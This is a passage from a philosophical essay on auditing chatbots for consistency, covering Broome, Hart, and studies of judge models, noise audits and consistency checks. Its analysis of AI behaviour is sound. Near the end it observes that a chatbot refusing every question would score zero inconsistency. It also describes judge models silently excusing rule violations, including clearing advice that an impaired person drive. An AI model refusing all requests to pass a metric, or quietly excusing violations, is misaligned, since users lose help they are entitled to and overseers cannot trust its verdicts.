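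Sen's argument therefore shows about as much as Hart's. A test of consistency needs something from outside, and in Sen's example one forbidden choice is enough. In another essay, *Is the idea of purely internal consistency of choice bizarre?*, he accepts that there are still pragmatic reasons for using the conditions, although nobody can defend or properly interpret them without an external reference. But Bossert and Suzumura start from a norm that is already precise. Etiquette about the last apple is clear, whereas a rule about medical advice comes with no list of forbidden replies, and people disagree about what the list would contain in borderline cases.

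### Broome and the danger of explaining everything

A theorist can remove the apparent inconsistency in the apple example by describing "taking an apple" and "taking the last apple" as different outcomes. The philosopher John Broome noticed that redescribing outcomes in this way could remove any apparent inconsistency.

His example, which Filipović (2024) sets out in detail in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, concerns a man called Maurice. Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome because cities bore him, and he prefers Rome to mountaineering because mountains frighten him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because he thinks turning down the mountains to stay in would be cowardly. His preferences are circular, so they violate transitivity, which requires anyone who prefers A to B and B to C to prefer A to C. Yet his explanation makes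 some sense, and it suggests a way to remove the circle by treating "staying at home" and "staying at home out of cowardice" as separate outcomes. Maurice ranks the first highest and the second lowest.

The trouble is that anybody can do this with any circle. Suppose someone prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. She can distinguish "X when the alternative is Y" from "X when the alternative is Z" and rank them as

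X (over Y) > Y > Z > X (over Z).

Her preferences no longer form a circle, and she did not have to give a reason for any of them. Filipović applies the method to an investor called Herb, who cares only about returns but whose preferences depend on which shares he sees side by side. He prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat. If "Fiat next to Renault" and "Fiat next to Volkswagen" can be different outcomes, Herb counts as consistent too. Broome concluded that transitivity places no constraint on preferences unless something limits which outcomes count as different.

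A company could defend its chatbot in the same way. If the chatbot answers a question but refuses the same question with a misspelling, the company can say that the spelling makes them different cases. If it answers a question on Monday and refuses it on Tuesday, the company can say the same about the day. If any difference could count, no chatbot would fail a consistency audit, so the auditor has to rule out at least some differences as excuses.

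Broome proposed a general principle that a theorist should treat two outcomes as distinct when some difference between them could justify a preference, and as the same otherwise. Alternatively, she can distinguish outcomes as finely as she likes, provided she requires people to be indifferent between outcomes with no such difference. Cowardice could justify a preference, so Maurice's circle may be acceptable.

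Filipović objects that the principle often gives no independent guidance. Suppose Maurice would spend his time at home watching a documentary about mountains, and would feel silly doing so after refusing to climb one. To decide whether feeling silly is a good enough reason to treat staying at home as two outcomes, we need to know whether the feeling changes the value of staying at home. But to know that, we need to know whether Maurice can rationally distinguish the outcomes. Filipović prefers to stop redescribing outcomes and accept that requirements such as transitivity hold in some domains but not others.

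Filipović's objection is serious for Broome's principle, which is meant to apply to every pair of outcomes and so amounts to a settled account of relevance. But a consistency requirement has content once somebody rules out even one difference as irrelevant. If the company accepts that a difference in spelling doesn't justify treating cases differently, its chatbot can fail an audit of A and B even if nobody knows what to say about the nurse. The emptiness problem therefore supports the claim that an audit needs some judgment of relevance, but not premise 4, which requires a settled account.

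### Natural properties

The most ambitious reply to the ugly duckling theorem comes from the American philosopher David Lewis. In a 1983 paper that Blumson quotes, Lewis agreed that if there is a property for every predicate, any two things share infinitely many properties. But he thought that some properties are more natural than others and that sharing the natural ones makes things alike. If he is right, the weights are objective and the auditor does not have to invent them. "Is misspelled or mentions a sedative" would have little weight because it lumps together unrelated things.

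This reply fits how people reason. Watanabe (1986), in *Epistemological Relativity*, grouped his duckling with Goodman's invented predicate "grue". A thing is grue if it is examined before a certain date and is green, or if it is not examined before then and is blue. Every emerald examined before that date was both green and grue, but nobody expects emeralds examined afterwards to be blue. A natural explanation is that "green", unlike "grue", picks out a real similarity.

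Saying which properties are natural is much harder. Lewis looked to physics for the most basic ones, such as charge and mass. Blumson replies that ordinary objects do not typically resemble each other in these respects, and questions about melatonin are even less likely to. A defender of natural properties can add complex ones built from the basic ones, but deciding which to add is surprisingly difficult. The philosopher David Armstrong accepted combinations with "and" but rejected combinations with "or". Suppose that "short" and "misspelled" are both properties of question B. By Armstrong's rule, "short and misspelled" is a property too. But "short" applies to exactly the same things as "short, or short and misspelled", which combines two properties with "or". The rule therefore excludes "short" unless it is the same property as "short and misspelled", and the same goes for "misspelled".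 Blumson, following an argument by John Bacon, concludes that on Armstrong's view each thing has at most one property, which would mean that any two different things have nothing in common.

The American philosopher W. V. Quine (1969) raised a more general difficulty with defining similarity by shared properties. If the properties that count are those that only significantly similar things share, he thought, then they are no clearer than kinds, and defining similarity by them is no better than leaving it undefined.

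Blumson proposes keeping all the properties and weighting them by naturalness or importance, under some logical constraints. A combination with "and" must weigh at least as much as each of its parts, and a combination with "or" must weigh no more than any of its parts. This handles the contrived predicates well. But the constraints treat "mentions no second drug" and "has correct spelling" the same way, so they do not settle whether A is more similar to B or to D. Blumson also leaves open whether the weights measure objective naturalness, as Lewis thought, or subjective importance, as Goodman did.

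Even a complete ranking of properties by naturalness would not determine which ones are relevant. A person's blood type is a more natural property than her nursing licence, which exists only because institutions issue licences. Yet nobody thinks the chatbot should consider the speaker's blood type, while people disagree about the licence. Naturalness is more useful in case D, since how a sedative and melatonin affect a child's body depends on biology, not on what the auditor believes. But these effects are a reason to treat D differently because the rule concerns medical advice, and they would be irrelevant under a rule against rude replies.

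### Shared practice and borderline cases

People seldom need a theory of natural properties to see that A and B are alike. Goodman himself thought similarity was clear enough in ordinary conversation, where context settles which respects matter, and he suspected that our standards of similarity come from our habits of prediction. Decock and Douven are more optimistic in *Similarity After Goodman* (2011). They draw on psychological models of how people judge similarity to argue that Goodman's criticisms contain valuable insights but do not justify dismissing the notion.

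An auditor could use this kind of research by asking several hundred people which of B, C and D they would treat like A when answering a medical question, and deriving her weights from their answers. Goodman discussed a similar case, psychologists' studies of colours and tones. He was willing to accept their results as a standard measure under laboratory conditions if several methods of comparison closely agreed, though he thought the results created the measure rather than uncovering an existing one. Similarly, the audit would still depend on a judgment of relevance, but it would be the respondents' judgment instead of the auditor's. That is a gain if the company suspects her of choosing pairs to make its chatbot look bad.

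Shared practice also rules out many candidate features. Nobody proposes that the chatbot should consider how many letters a question contains or whether it arrived at an odd-numbered minute. Whether practice helps in borderline cases is a harder question, and the answer depends on what people are unsure about. Reasonable people can disagree about whether a general answer to A is advice that calls for a clinician, and still agree that the spelling makes no difference. Practice can then establish that A and B are alike even though the right verdict on both is in doubt.

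The survey helps much less when people are unsure whether the cases are alike. A hospital pharmacist might tell a nurse more than she would tell a parent. Someone on a public advice line, who can't check a caller's profession, might tell them both the same thing. Both practices are sensible, and the chatbot's situation resembles both the pharmacist's and the adviser's. If 55% of respondents said that the nurse's question was like the parent's, the auditor would know what most of them thought, but the other 45% would not have made a mistake about similarity. If asked to defend their answers, people on either side would probably talk about whether the rule is meant to protect people who cannot judge medical advice for themselves or to stop the chatbot from doing a clinician's job at all.

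## The reply that the rule or its purpose settles relevance

People who disagree about the nurse soon start arguing about what the rule is for. A defender of consistency audits can welcome this, because if the company's rule, or its reason for having the rule, determines whether a nurse's training matters, then the auditor doesn't have to supply her own criterion of relevance, and premise 3 of the objection is false. Hart himself gave this reply shortly after remarking that "treat like cases alike" is an empty form.

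### Applying a law and criticising it

Someone who complains of injustice may be criticising a law or the way officials applied it. If she is criticising the law, she cannot take her criterion of relevance from it, because she disputes the distinctions it draws. But when officials apply a law, Hart wrote in *Justice and Morality*, the relevant resemblances and differences "are determined by the law itself", so someone criticising how they applied it can take her criterion from the law. To apply the law against murder justly is to apply it impartially to all those, and only those, who have done what it forbids. To do this, a judge needs the legal definition of murder and has to keep prejudice and self-interest out of her decision, but she does not need a theory of which differences between human beings matter.

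Hart explained some familiar rules of procedure in the same way. A court must hear both sides, and nobody may be a judge in his own cause. These rules make it more likely that a judge will act on the features the law mentions and not on her friendship with the accused, but they don't help her decide which features of a killing are important.

Hart's hardest example is a law that bars black people from public parks. He condemned it as unjust because colour is irrelevant to who should enjoy a park. Yet he saw no absurdity in saying that officials had administered it justly if they punished only people who had broken it and gave each a fair trial. Officials must attend to colour when they apply this law, even though colour is irrelevant to whether the law should exist.

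Hart had connected this with the idea of a rule in a 1957 lecture, published the next year as *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*. Rules are general, so anyone who applies one is committed to treating alike the cases that share the "general elements specified in the rules". He warned that this guarantees very little, since officials could apply hideously oppressive laws with "the most pedantic impartiality". *Hart on the role of justice in the concept of law* (2022) describes his view as combining the precept with legal criteria for which cases are alike, and argues that the view need not depend on principles of justice from outside the law.

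Like someone who criticises officials, an auditor of the chatbot is asking whether it applies the company's rule consistently, and she can leave aside whether the rule is a good one. Suppose the company had written "do not state a dose of any medicine for a child under twelve". The child's age and whether a reply states a dose would then be relevant. Spelling and the speaker's profession would not, so A, B and C would be like cases. The auditor would rely on a relevance criterion, but she would have taken it from the company. A colleague who thought the rule far too strict could use the same criterion and get the same inconsistency rate.

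### What a rule's purpose adds

The rule in the running example is less definite. It forbids "medical advice that calls for a clinician", and those words do not settle whether the speaker's profession matters. Hart thought that in such cases a law's purpose sometimes makes the relevant differences "scarcely open to dispute". If a law provides for the relief of poverty, for example, officials should consider how much each claimant needs.

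Hart's examples about legal capacity show how far a shared purpose can settle which features are relevant. The law denies children the power to make wills and contracts because they lack the capacity to use it rationally. People who wanted to deny women such powers claimed that women lacked the same capacity. Hart pointed out that, by arguing this way, they accepted capacity as the criterion. The only remaining disagreement was whether women had that capacity, which is a factual question, and those who said women lacked it had no evidence.

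Hart wrote this about which differences a just law should recognise, not about how to read an unclear law. But in his lecture he gives purposes a similar role in interpretation. Suppose a rule forbids taking a stolen vehicle across state lines, and somebody flies a stolen aeroplane from one state to another. A judge cannot determine by logic whether an aeroplane is a vehicle, but if she considers the rule's aims, she at least has a reason for her answer. These aims need not be moral. Hart observed that judges under a tyranny can choose criminal sentences intelligently in light of the regime's aims. An auditor can therefore work from the company's purpose without approving of it, even if that purpose is mainly to avoid lawsuits.

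Joseph Tussman and Jacobus tenBroek turned this idea into a test for American constitutional law in *The Equal Protection of the Laws*, a 1949 article. They argued that a law classifies people reasonably if it includes everyone who is similarly situated with respect to the law's purpose. A classification can fail by covering too few people, too many, or both at once. Suppose the company wants to protect people who cannot judge medical advice for themselves. If its chatbot refuses everybody, it covers too many people, because some need no protection. If it answers everyone who claims to be a nurse, it covers too few, because some of those people do need protection. The auditor can describe both mistakes by referring to the company's purpose, without a further theory of likeness.

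This approach handles cases B and D easily. If the rule exists to protect patients, the parent's spelling in B is irrelevant because it doesn't change what melatonin does to a child. The sedative in D may change that, so D is relevantly different from A. The auditor can reach both conclusions from the rule's purpose and a little pharmacology, without having to know whether the chatbot should answer A.

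### Borderline cases and competing purposes

The reply is less convincing when the rule's wording doesn't settle the case. According to *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, law works only because people share a capacity to recognise particular acts as instances of general classes. That capacity is enough to apply the park rule to motor cars, but roller skates take more thought. Brian Bix, a legal philosopher, describes Hart's method as a mixture of paradigms and criteria. The interpreter starts with a motor car, the sort of thing the rule was aimed at, and then considers how roller skates or a toy car compare with it.

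This comparison raises the original difficulty again. Roller skates have wheels and carry a person, as a car does, but they have no engine and make little noise. To judge whether they are enough like a car, an interpreter has to decide which of these features count under the rule, which is what she had hoped to learn from the rule itself. Although she can read the criterion from the words in plain cases, in borderline cases she needs the criterion to know what the words cover.

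*A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (Dong, Thorburn and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a classroom policy that forbids students to use AI for their homework, and a student who uses it to quiz herself on the course material. The policy clearly doesn't prohibit this, but it doesn't address it either. To measure ambiguity, the paper therefore asks each rater both whether a policy permits a case and whether it prohibits the case. A rater who answers no to both counts as undecided, and the measure adds this indecision to the disagreement between raters.

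Asking about a rule's purpose may not resolve such cases, because a rule can have several purposes. The nurse's training matters if the company wants to protect people who cannot judge medical advice for themselves, at least if the chatbot has some reason to believe her. Her training is irrelevant if the company wants the chatbot to do no clinical work for anybody. If the company wants to reduce its legal risk, the answer depends on whether a court would excuse a company that relied on an unverified claim. The company may well have all three aims without having ranked them, because it had no need to until somebody thought of C.

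Stating the purpose more generally hides the conflict without removing it. Everyone can agree that the rule should protect patients' health. But someone who wants to answer the nurse can say that good information helps her look after the child, and someone who wants to refuse her can say that she may not be a nurse. A narrower statement, such as "protect people without medical training from advice they cannot assess", supports treating the nurse differently because whoever wrote it had already decided that training matters. So an auditor who chooses how generally to state the purpose may also be choosing the answer.

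Factual uncertainty weakens the reply less. Suppose the company confirms that it wants to protect people who cannot assess advice. The auditor still doesn't know how many of those who claim to be nurses are telling the truth. The purpose gives the chatbot a fairly good reason to treat C differently if nine in ten are, but hardly any if only one in ten is. This would be hard to find out, but it is a factual question, like Hart's question about capacity, and no longer a dispute about which features count.

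A rule's drafters may sometimes have no common purpose. He and colleagues note that ambiguous drafting can help to build consensus, because each drafter can expect the text to be read the way she prefers. If a company's doctors and lawyers agreed on "calls for a clinician" for this reason, an auditor who looks for the purpose behind the phrase will find two purposes. It is unclear how often this happens. Dong and colleagues tested whether ambiguous statements attracted broader support in two large public discussions, and found no such relationship. But the participants were voting on statements in public, not drafting a policy together, so the result is only weak evidence about companies.

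### Rewriting rules until interpreters agree

Legislatures and government agencies often deal with an unclear rule by amending it. He and colleagues, whose five judge models disagreed so often about Anthropic's principles, tried to do the same for AI. They observed that AI developers usually leave no equivalent of the debates and reports that help courts work out what a legislature wanted. Their method works without such a record. It revises a rule's wording until a panel of reasonable interpreters agrees on how to apply it.

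For the panel they used one language model with twelve different instructions on how to read a rule, most of them adapted from the working principles of American courts. One instruction was to read narrowly and keep to the text. Another was to read broadly, with the purpose in view. They measured disagreement by entropy. If a share p of the panel finds that a response complies with the rule and everyone else finds that it does not, the entropy is

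D = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p).

It is 0 when the panel is unanimous and 1 when it splits evenly. A single dissenter among twelve gives about 0.41.

They chose the five rules out of 56 that divided the panel most and had a smaller model propose new wordings. They then tested the new wordings on 5,000 real chatbot conversations that they had kept out of the drafting. In shortened form, the rules and their average entropies were:

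| The response must originally | Entropy | The response must, as rewritten | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | 0.265 | Not promote or condone them | 0.027 |
| Respect everyone's privacy, family and property | 0.345 | Not infringe upon them | 0.096 |
| Respect freedom of thought, expression and religion | 0.317 | Contain nothing that violates it | 0.051 |
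| Minimise overall threats to humanity | 0.413 | Prioritise actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.033 |
| Minimise long-term risks for humanity | 0.337 | Prioritise actions that reduce long-term risks | 0.016 |

The fall is large for all five. Seven people also compared the old and new wordings, and He and colleagues kept a new wording only if most of the seven thought it had not substantially changed the meaning.

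The first three rewrites nevertheless have something in common. Each replaces a duty to do something with a duty to avoid something. Consider a response that explains how to bake bread. A strict reader could say that it fails to discourage torture, and a more relaxed reader could say that it complies because torture never came up. But nobody could say that it promotes torture. Under the new wording, the great mass of ordinary conversations that have nothing to do with torture are no longer borderline, which probably explains much of the fall. He and colleagues themselves remark that the two versions of this rule differ in meaning, since one demands an explicit denunciation and the other only prohibits approval. (Their discussion has the versions the other way round from their list of rules.)

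They also tried leaving the text unchanged and giving every interpreter the same instruction on how to read it. They used the same panel of five models and the five rules on which those models disagreed most. Disagreement was at or near its highest when the models had no such instruction. How much an instruction helped depended on the rule. Many different instructions reduced disagreement over the rule against making unsupported assumptions about the user, but only a few did so for the rule about desiring "humanity's benefit".

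The comparison between the narrow and broad instructions is the part of this work that is hardest to reconcile with the view that rules settle relevance. When the two instructions led a model to opposite verdicts on the same response, He and colleagues checked which verdict the model gave with no instruction. On average, all five models' verdicts matched the broad reading, but for a few rules, including one against toxicity and racism, most models' verdicts matched the narrow one. A model may therefore apply one rule by its purpose and another by its words without being told to. An auditor who takes her criterion from the rule must also choose between these readings, and the rule's text does not settle the choice. Imposing one reading on everybody would probably improve agreement, but He and colleagues acknowledge that this does not guarantee a match with what the rule's author intended.

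### Whether neighbouring rules can excuse a violation

Most rules belong to a larger set, and the other rules in the set may affect what each one requires. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, tested whether models judge a rule the same way on its own and alongside other rules. This is an unusual consistency audit because the conversation and the rule being judged stay the same, and only the presence of other rules changes.

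They used a simplified version of OpenAI's Model Spec with 57 short rules, 500 conversations and six judge models, and they repeated every judgment five times. In one kind of call the judge saw the whole set C and decided whether the response in conversation s violated it. In the other kind it saw a single rule c. They scored "yes" as 1, "unsure" as ½ and "no" as 0, and called the judge inconsistent whenever

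Y_C(s) ≠ max Y_c(s), taking the maximum over all rules c in C.

In other words, the verdict on the whole set should be as severe as the most severe verdict on any one rule.

One of their conversations is almost identical to case A. A tired parent demands a plain yes or no on whether melatonin is safe for a ten-year-old. The response calls it generally safe for short-term use and suggests trying it for a few weeks. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when it was given only the rule against regulated advice, but found none when it was given all 57 rules, including that one.

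The judges were inconsistent on roughly 10–30% of the conversations when given two randomly chosen rules, and on 40–80% when given all 57. Liao and colleagues also compared verdicts on each rule separately. Depending on the judge, 65–79% of the rules showed a statistically significant change, and the judge was almost always more lenient when given the whole set.

The increase with the number of rules is hard to interpret, because the maximum counts a stray "yes" on any rule, and more rules give more chances for one. Suppose that, among conversations a judge clears when it sees the whole set, each rule judged alone has an independent 1% chance of producing a "yes". The judge would then be inconsistent on about 2% of these conversations with two rules and on 1 − 0.99⁵⁷, or about 44%, with all 57. Rates could therefore rise steeply even if the judge read each rule no more leniently in a large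 set than in a small one. The rule-by-rule comparison is better evidence of leniency. Liao and colleagues also ruled out mistakes in combining the verdicts. They had the judges list a verdict on every rule before giving one on the set, and the set verdict almost always matched the listed ones.

It doesn't follow that the lenient verdicts are mistakes. The formula assumes that violating any rule violates the set. Liao and colleagues allowed for stated exceptions. When a judge considered a single rule, they also gave it any other rules mentioned in that rule and any rules about priority. But the formula rules out unstated exceptions, where a neighbouring rule changes what this one requires.

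Lawyers accept excuses of this sort. Under the whole-text canon, a principle of legal interpretation that Liao and colleagues quote, a "text must be construed as a whole". Under a related canon, interpreters should read provisions as compatible with each other. Consider "Be concise and conversational", one of the rules on which verdicts changed most. A judge who sees only this rule may well fault a long answer to a complicated question. But the set also contains "Be thorough but efficient" and a rule about adapting length to the user's objectives. Once she has read these, she has a good reason to excuse the long answer. Her two verdicts are inconsistent according to the formula, but a lawyer could say that she understood the rule better after reading the others.

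Some lenient verdicts are harder to defend. In another conversation, a woman who feels "a bit buzzed" writes from a car that her much drunker husband is driving. She asks whether she should take the wheel, and the response tells her to. GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model, judged that the response broke the rule against encouraging illicit behaviour when given only that rule. When given the whole set, it judged that the response encouraged safe behaviour. One of the other rules requires the chatbot to try to prevent imminent harm, but the response could have told the couple that neither should drive and that they should call for help. That rule is therefore a weak defence of telling an impaired person to drive.

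Liao and colleagues accept that interpreting one rule in the light of others can be appropriate. They object that a judge model does this without stating that it has done so, whereas the law handles such interactions explicitly, in the text of statutes or through settled hierarchies such as the priority of American federal law over state law. They are only partly right about the law, because courts need the whole-text canon most when a statute does not explain how its provisions fit together. Their objection to the lack of explanation is stronger, because a developer who receives only "no violation" has no argument to review, whereas, as He and colleagues stress, a court's reading of a statute can be appealed.

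Writing the hierarchy down did not solve the problem either. When Liao and colleagues restored the Model Spec's five levels of authority, inconsistency fell significantly for three judges, rose significantly for two and did not clearly change for the sixth.

They had more success with retraining. They rewarded Gemma-4-31B, a Google model, when its verdict on the whole set agreed with the most severe of its original verdicts on single rules. On conversations not seen in training, its inconsistency rate fell from 0.709 to 0.375. It changed 36.4% of its verdicts on the whole set and only 3.7% of its verdicts on single rules, so it had moved in the intended direction. But Liao and colleagues say it would be "equally valid" to train the model to judge single rules as leniently as it judged the set.

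Applying the direction they chose to Claude's verdicts on the melatonin response would produce a violation, and applying the opposite one would clear the response. The inconsistency rate would fall either way, even if the training had made the model consistently wrong. A developer choosing between the two directions has to decide whether the other 56 rules should affect what counts as regulated advice. That is a judgment about relevance, and the formula was already built on the assumption that they should not.

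### Discovering relevance or legislating it

A defender of the rule could say that rewriting it only makes explicit a criterion that was already there. At the end of his lecture, Hart considered a similar claim by Fuller, who had borrowed an example from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. Someone asks me to show the children a game, I teach them to gamble with dice, and he protests, "I did not mean that sort of game." He had not thought of dice, yet he is surely right about what he meant. It would be odd to say that he has only now decided to exclude them.

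Hart agreed that this experience is real and that we misdescribe it if we call it a choice, but he thought it was rare in law. Judges usually face alternatives that are "too nearly equal in attraction" for any of them to seem the only natural reading, so they have to choose within the limits set by existing law.

The dice example suggests a rough test for a rewritten rule, which is to show the rule's author a case she hadn't considered and ask whether one answer is what she meant all along. The rule about torture would probably pass. Hardly anyone who wrote it would have wanted a bread recipe to denounce torture, so the new wording may be closer to her meaning than the original. The rule about long-term risks is less likely to pass. An action can reduce a risk without reducing it as far as possible, so an author who chose "minimise" deliberately would object to the change, even though it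 brought the entropy down to 0.016. The seven people who checked the rewrites could say whether the meaning seemed to have shifted, but they had not written the rules.

Liao and colleagues built a tool, RuleForge, that goes further. One part of it amends the rules while another searches for conversations in which the amended rules are still ambiguous. They ran it ten times and tested the two most promising sets of rules on 500 new conversations. Under these sets, 17.8% and 21.4% of the conversations went from inconsistent to consistent, and 4.0% went from consistent to inconsistent. Both sets contained new rules that ranked the others and exempted some of them. The tool penalises changes that depart from the original intent, but it has to estimate that intent from the text, and a text that left the ranking open is poor evidence of how its author would have ranked the rules. These additions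 look more like legislation than discoveries about what the original rules meant, and Liao and colleagues sensibly insist that people check whatever the tool produces.

Case C shows why agreement alone cannot settle which features are relevant. The company could add either "whoever is asking" or "unless the user says that she is a clinician" to its rule about medical advice. Either addition would probably bring a panel close to unanimity about the nurse, but only the first would make A and C alike under the rule. If two opposite amendments reduce disagreement equally well, the reduction is no evidence that either was what the rule meant. Scores of this kind are also relative to the chosen cases and raters, as Dong and colleagues point out, so agreement among twelve versions of one model need not extend to the nurses and parents who use the chatbot.

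A company may properly make new rules for its own chatbot. A court may have to interpret laws written by legislators who died centuries ago, but an auditor can ask the company whether a nurse's training should make a difference. If the company answers, the criterion for C comes from the rule's author, and premise 3 fails for that comparison. This is true whether the company is recalling its original purpose or deciding the question for the first time.

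But she should ask before she reports any results. In the imaginary audit described earlier, the chatbot passes if the nurse's profession is relevant and fails badly if it isn't. A company that already knows this has an obvious reason to say it always meant to treat nurses differently.

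## The reply that an audit needs only agreed irrelevant differences

If the company refuses to say whether a nurse's training matters, or hasn't decided, the auditor can leave the nurse out and test the chatbot only on differences that everyone agrees should not count. She can know that spelling is irrelevant to a rule about medical advice without knowing everything that is relevant to it. The same goes for the order in which a form lists its options, or which clerk opened the file. This reply accepts that an audit needs some judgment of relevance but rejects premise 4, the claim that nobody can judge even one difference irrelevant without a settled account of relevance.

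Defenders of premise 4 say that spelling looks easy only to someone who already knows what the rule is for. But the auditor can be unsure what the rule is for and still be sure about spelling. The company's rule had three possible purposes:

| Difference from A | Protect people who cannot judge advice | Keep the chatbot out of clinical work | Reduce legal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| B: spelling | Irrelevant | Irrelevant | Irrelevant |
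| C: says she is a nurse | Relevant, if credible | Irrelevant | Depends on the courts |
| D: child takes a sedative | Relevant | Relevant | Relevant |

An auditor who cannot tell which purpose the company had in mind can still count A and B as a like pair, because spelling is irrelevant under all three purposes. She must also judge that no other serious purpose would make spelling matter. She could be wrong about that, but the judgment is much weaker than an account of relevance that settles every comparison.

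### One file and many judges

People used this method on human decision-makers long before they used it on chatbots. In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein call it a noise audit. An organisation gives the same file to several of its professionals, who decide it separately, and then measures how far their decisions differ. Nobody has to know the right decision, and since there is only one case, nobody has to find two similar ones. The audit tests the organisation as a whole. Which employee handles a file varies much as a chatbot's random choices vary from call to call, and a customer's insurance premium should not depend on which underwriter sets it.

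Two of the three ran such an audit at an insurance company. *How noisy is your company*, in strategy+business, reports a median difference of 55% between the prices the company's underwriters set for identical policies, and of 43% between its claims adjusters' payouts for identical claims. When the book's authors asked 828 senior executives how much variation they expected in expert judgments, the median guess was 10%.

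In *Noise in judicial decision‐making*, Uhl and Pickett (2025) compared the judgments of 232 candidates in a Polish examination for future judges, which had not been planned as a noise audit. Each candidate had spent 390 minutes on the same court file of more than 100 pages. Cambridge's Institute of Criminology reports that 54% gave the offender a suspended prison sentence, 30% community service, 9% an unsuspended prison term and 5% a fine. On those figures, two candidates picked at random would choose different kinds of sentence about 60% of the time. Uhl had looked for a single file because a researcher comparing real cases can never hold every factor constant. "There are no two identical cases," he said, which is the difficulty Hart described.

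Judges given the same file may still fill its gaps differently, and so not be sentencing like cases. Clancy, Bartolomeo and colleagues (1981), in *Sentence Decisionmaking*, gave 264 American federal judges sixteen invented cases, each described by seven facts, and conceded that the judges might have disagreed less if they had known more. If the file doesn't say whether a robber had a job, one judge may assume that he did and another that he didn't. The Polish file was long enough to make this less likely.

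The judges may also disagree about what matters. For four of the sixteen cases, chosen at random in each interview, Clancy and colleagues asked the judge what goal the sentence was meant to achieve. The possible answers included deterrence, rehabilitation and retribution. A judge who cares about an offender's prospects of reform and one who cares only about his crime have different relevance criteria, and may sentence him differently. A noise audit can reveal the effects of that disagreement without the auditor taking a side in it. She only has to hold that the offender's sentence should not depend on which judge he got.

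### Checks on answers nobody can verify

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, brought the idea to AI systems whose decisions people cannot grade, either because the system is better than they are or because the answer is unknown. If f(x) is the model's answer to input x, a check has the form

P(x₁, x₂, …) ⟹ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …).

P is a relation between inputs that a person can verify, and Q is a relation that the right answers must have whenever P holds. For the chatbot, P could be "differ only in spelling" and Q could be "get the same verdict". Judging that a difference is irrelevant means claiming that P guarantees Q.

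In chess, that claim follows from the rules. When a position has no pawns and neither side can castle, rotating or mirroring the board does not change who will win. Fluri and colleagues rotated and mirrored 200,000 such positions and compared the evaluations of Leela Chess Zero, a program far stronger than any human player. On a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, the evaluations differed by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of positions and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. When two evaluations differ by more than 0.5, even a novice can tell that at least one is badly wrong, without knowing which.

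In their legal example, they asked GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects, and then made each suspect's criminal record better or worse. In 78 cases, or 5%, the model first denied bail and then granted it when the record got worse. A criminal record is relevant to bail, so the two versions of each case differ in a relevant way. But someone who has no idea how much weight a felony deserves can still hold that committing one should not help a suspect get bail. Agreement on whether a feature counts for or against a decision is therefore enough for a check, even if nobody agrees how much it counts.

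Later work has mostly extended these checks to more relations between answers. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, applied ten rules of probability to models' forecasts. They set the tolerance so that a forecaster failed if, for example, it gave the two main American parties a combined 110% chance of winning the presidency. More consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate. The correlation was above 0.9 for some rules, but others gave little information about accuracy. Adjusting a model's forecasts to satisfy particular rules did not make the forecasts more accurate or more consistent on the remaining rules.

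*No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025) is based on disagreements between models that judge other models' answers. Suppose two judges answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions and differ on 30. Exactly one judge is right on each of those 30, and both may be right on the other 70, so together they have at most 70 + 70 + 30 = 170 correct answers. At least one judge therefore has 85 or fewer. An auditor who needs 90% accuracy can conclude, without knowing any of the correct answers, that at least one judge falls short.

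All of these methods assume that each question has a correct answer, even if nobody knows it. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (2025) restricts its logic to factual questions with a fixed number of possible answers. A vague rule may not meet this condition, because it may permit more than one reply in a borderline case. Different replies to A and B would then indicate that spelling had affected the outcome, but not that either reply was wrong.

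### Priest's audit of consumer complaints

Priest (2026), in *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, tested a decision of this looser kind, namely what a bank should do about a customer's complaint. The complaints came from a public database kept by the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini, each rewrote every complaint in 36 styles, one for each combination of age (young or old), setting (urban, suburban or rural), education (high school or college) and socioeconomic status (low, middle or high). The models were told to change the style and preserve every fact.

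Three systems then chose between no action, a non-monetary remedy such as correcting a record, and a payment. Two were the same OpenAI models, and each decided the complaints it had rewritten. The third, Jev, returns a probability for each option instead of a single answer. Priest explored the method on 2,000 complaints, registered the main hypotheses, and then tested them once on 1,000 new complaints, which yielded 72,000 rewrites.

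On average, style made little difference. Older, college-educated and higher-status styles did slightly better, but on the new complaints the largest gap in the rate of payment was 0.47 percentage points, between college and high-school styles with GPT-4o-mini. When Priest pooled all 3,000 complaints, the largest gap was 0.84 points, between high and low socioeconomic status.

Wording affected individual complainants more than these averages show. Two versions of the same complaint got different payment decisions 3.8% of the time from GPT-4o-mini, 6.3% from GPT-5-mini and 2.6–3.3% from Jev. GPT-5-mini's payment decision varied across the 36 styles for 22.9% of complaints. A group gap can miss these differences because it is a net figure. If a college style wins a payment for one customer and loses it for another, the changes cancel in the average, even though both customers' outcomes depended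 on wording.

A disagreement rate of 3.8% is larger than it seems, because GPT-4o-mini awarded a payment in only 8.6% of cases. Awarding payments at random at that rate would produce different decisions in 15.7% of pairs (2 × 0.086 × 0.914). GPT-4o-mini's decisions differed about a quarter as often.

Most of this instability had little to do with the kind of person a style suggested. In Jev's case, the writer's apparent background accounted for about 1.6% of the variation between versions of a complaint, counting only effects that appeared in both models' rewrites. The choice of rewriting model accounted for 47%. Another 39% came mostly from the wording of the particular rewrite, though the design could not rule out some effects of background there. About 12% came from option order and random variation.

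#### Positive controls

A system can also be consistent because its verdicts don't depend on the input. For example, a chatbot that refuses every question has an inconsistency rate of zero. To rule this out, an auditor adds a positive control, an edit to the input that should change the verdict.

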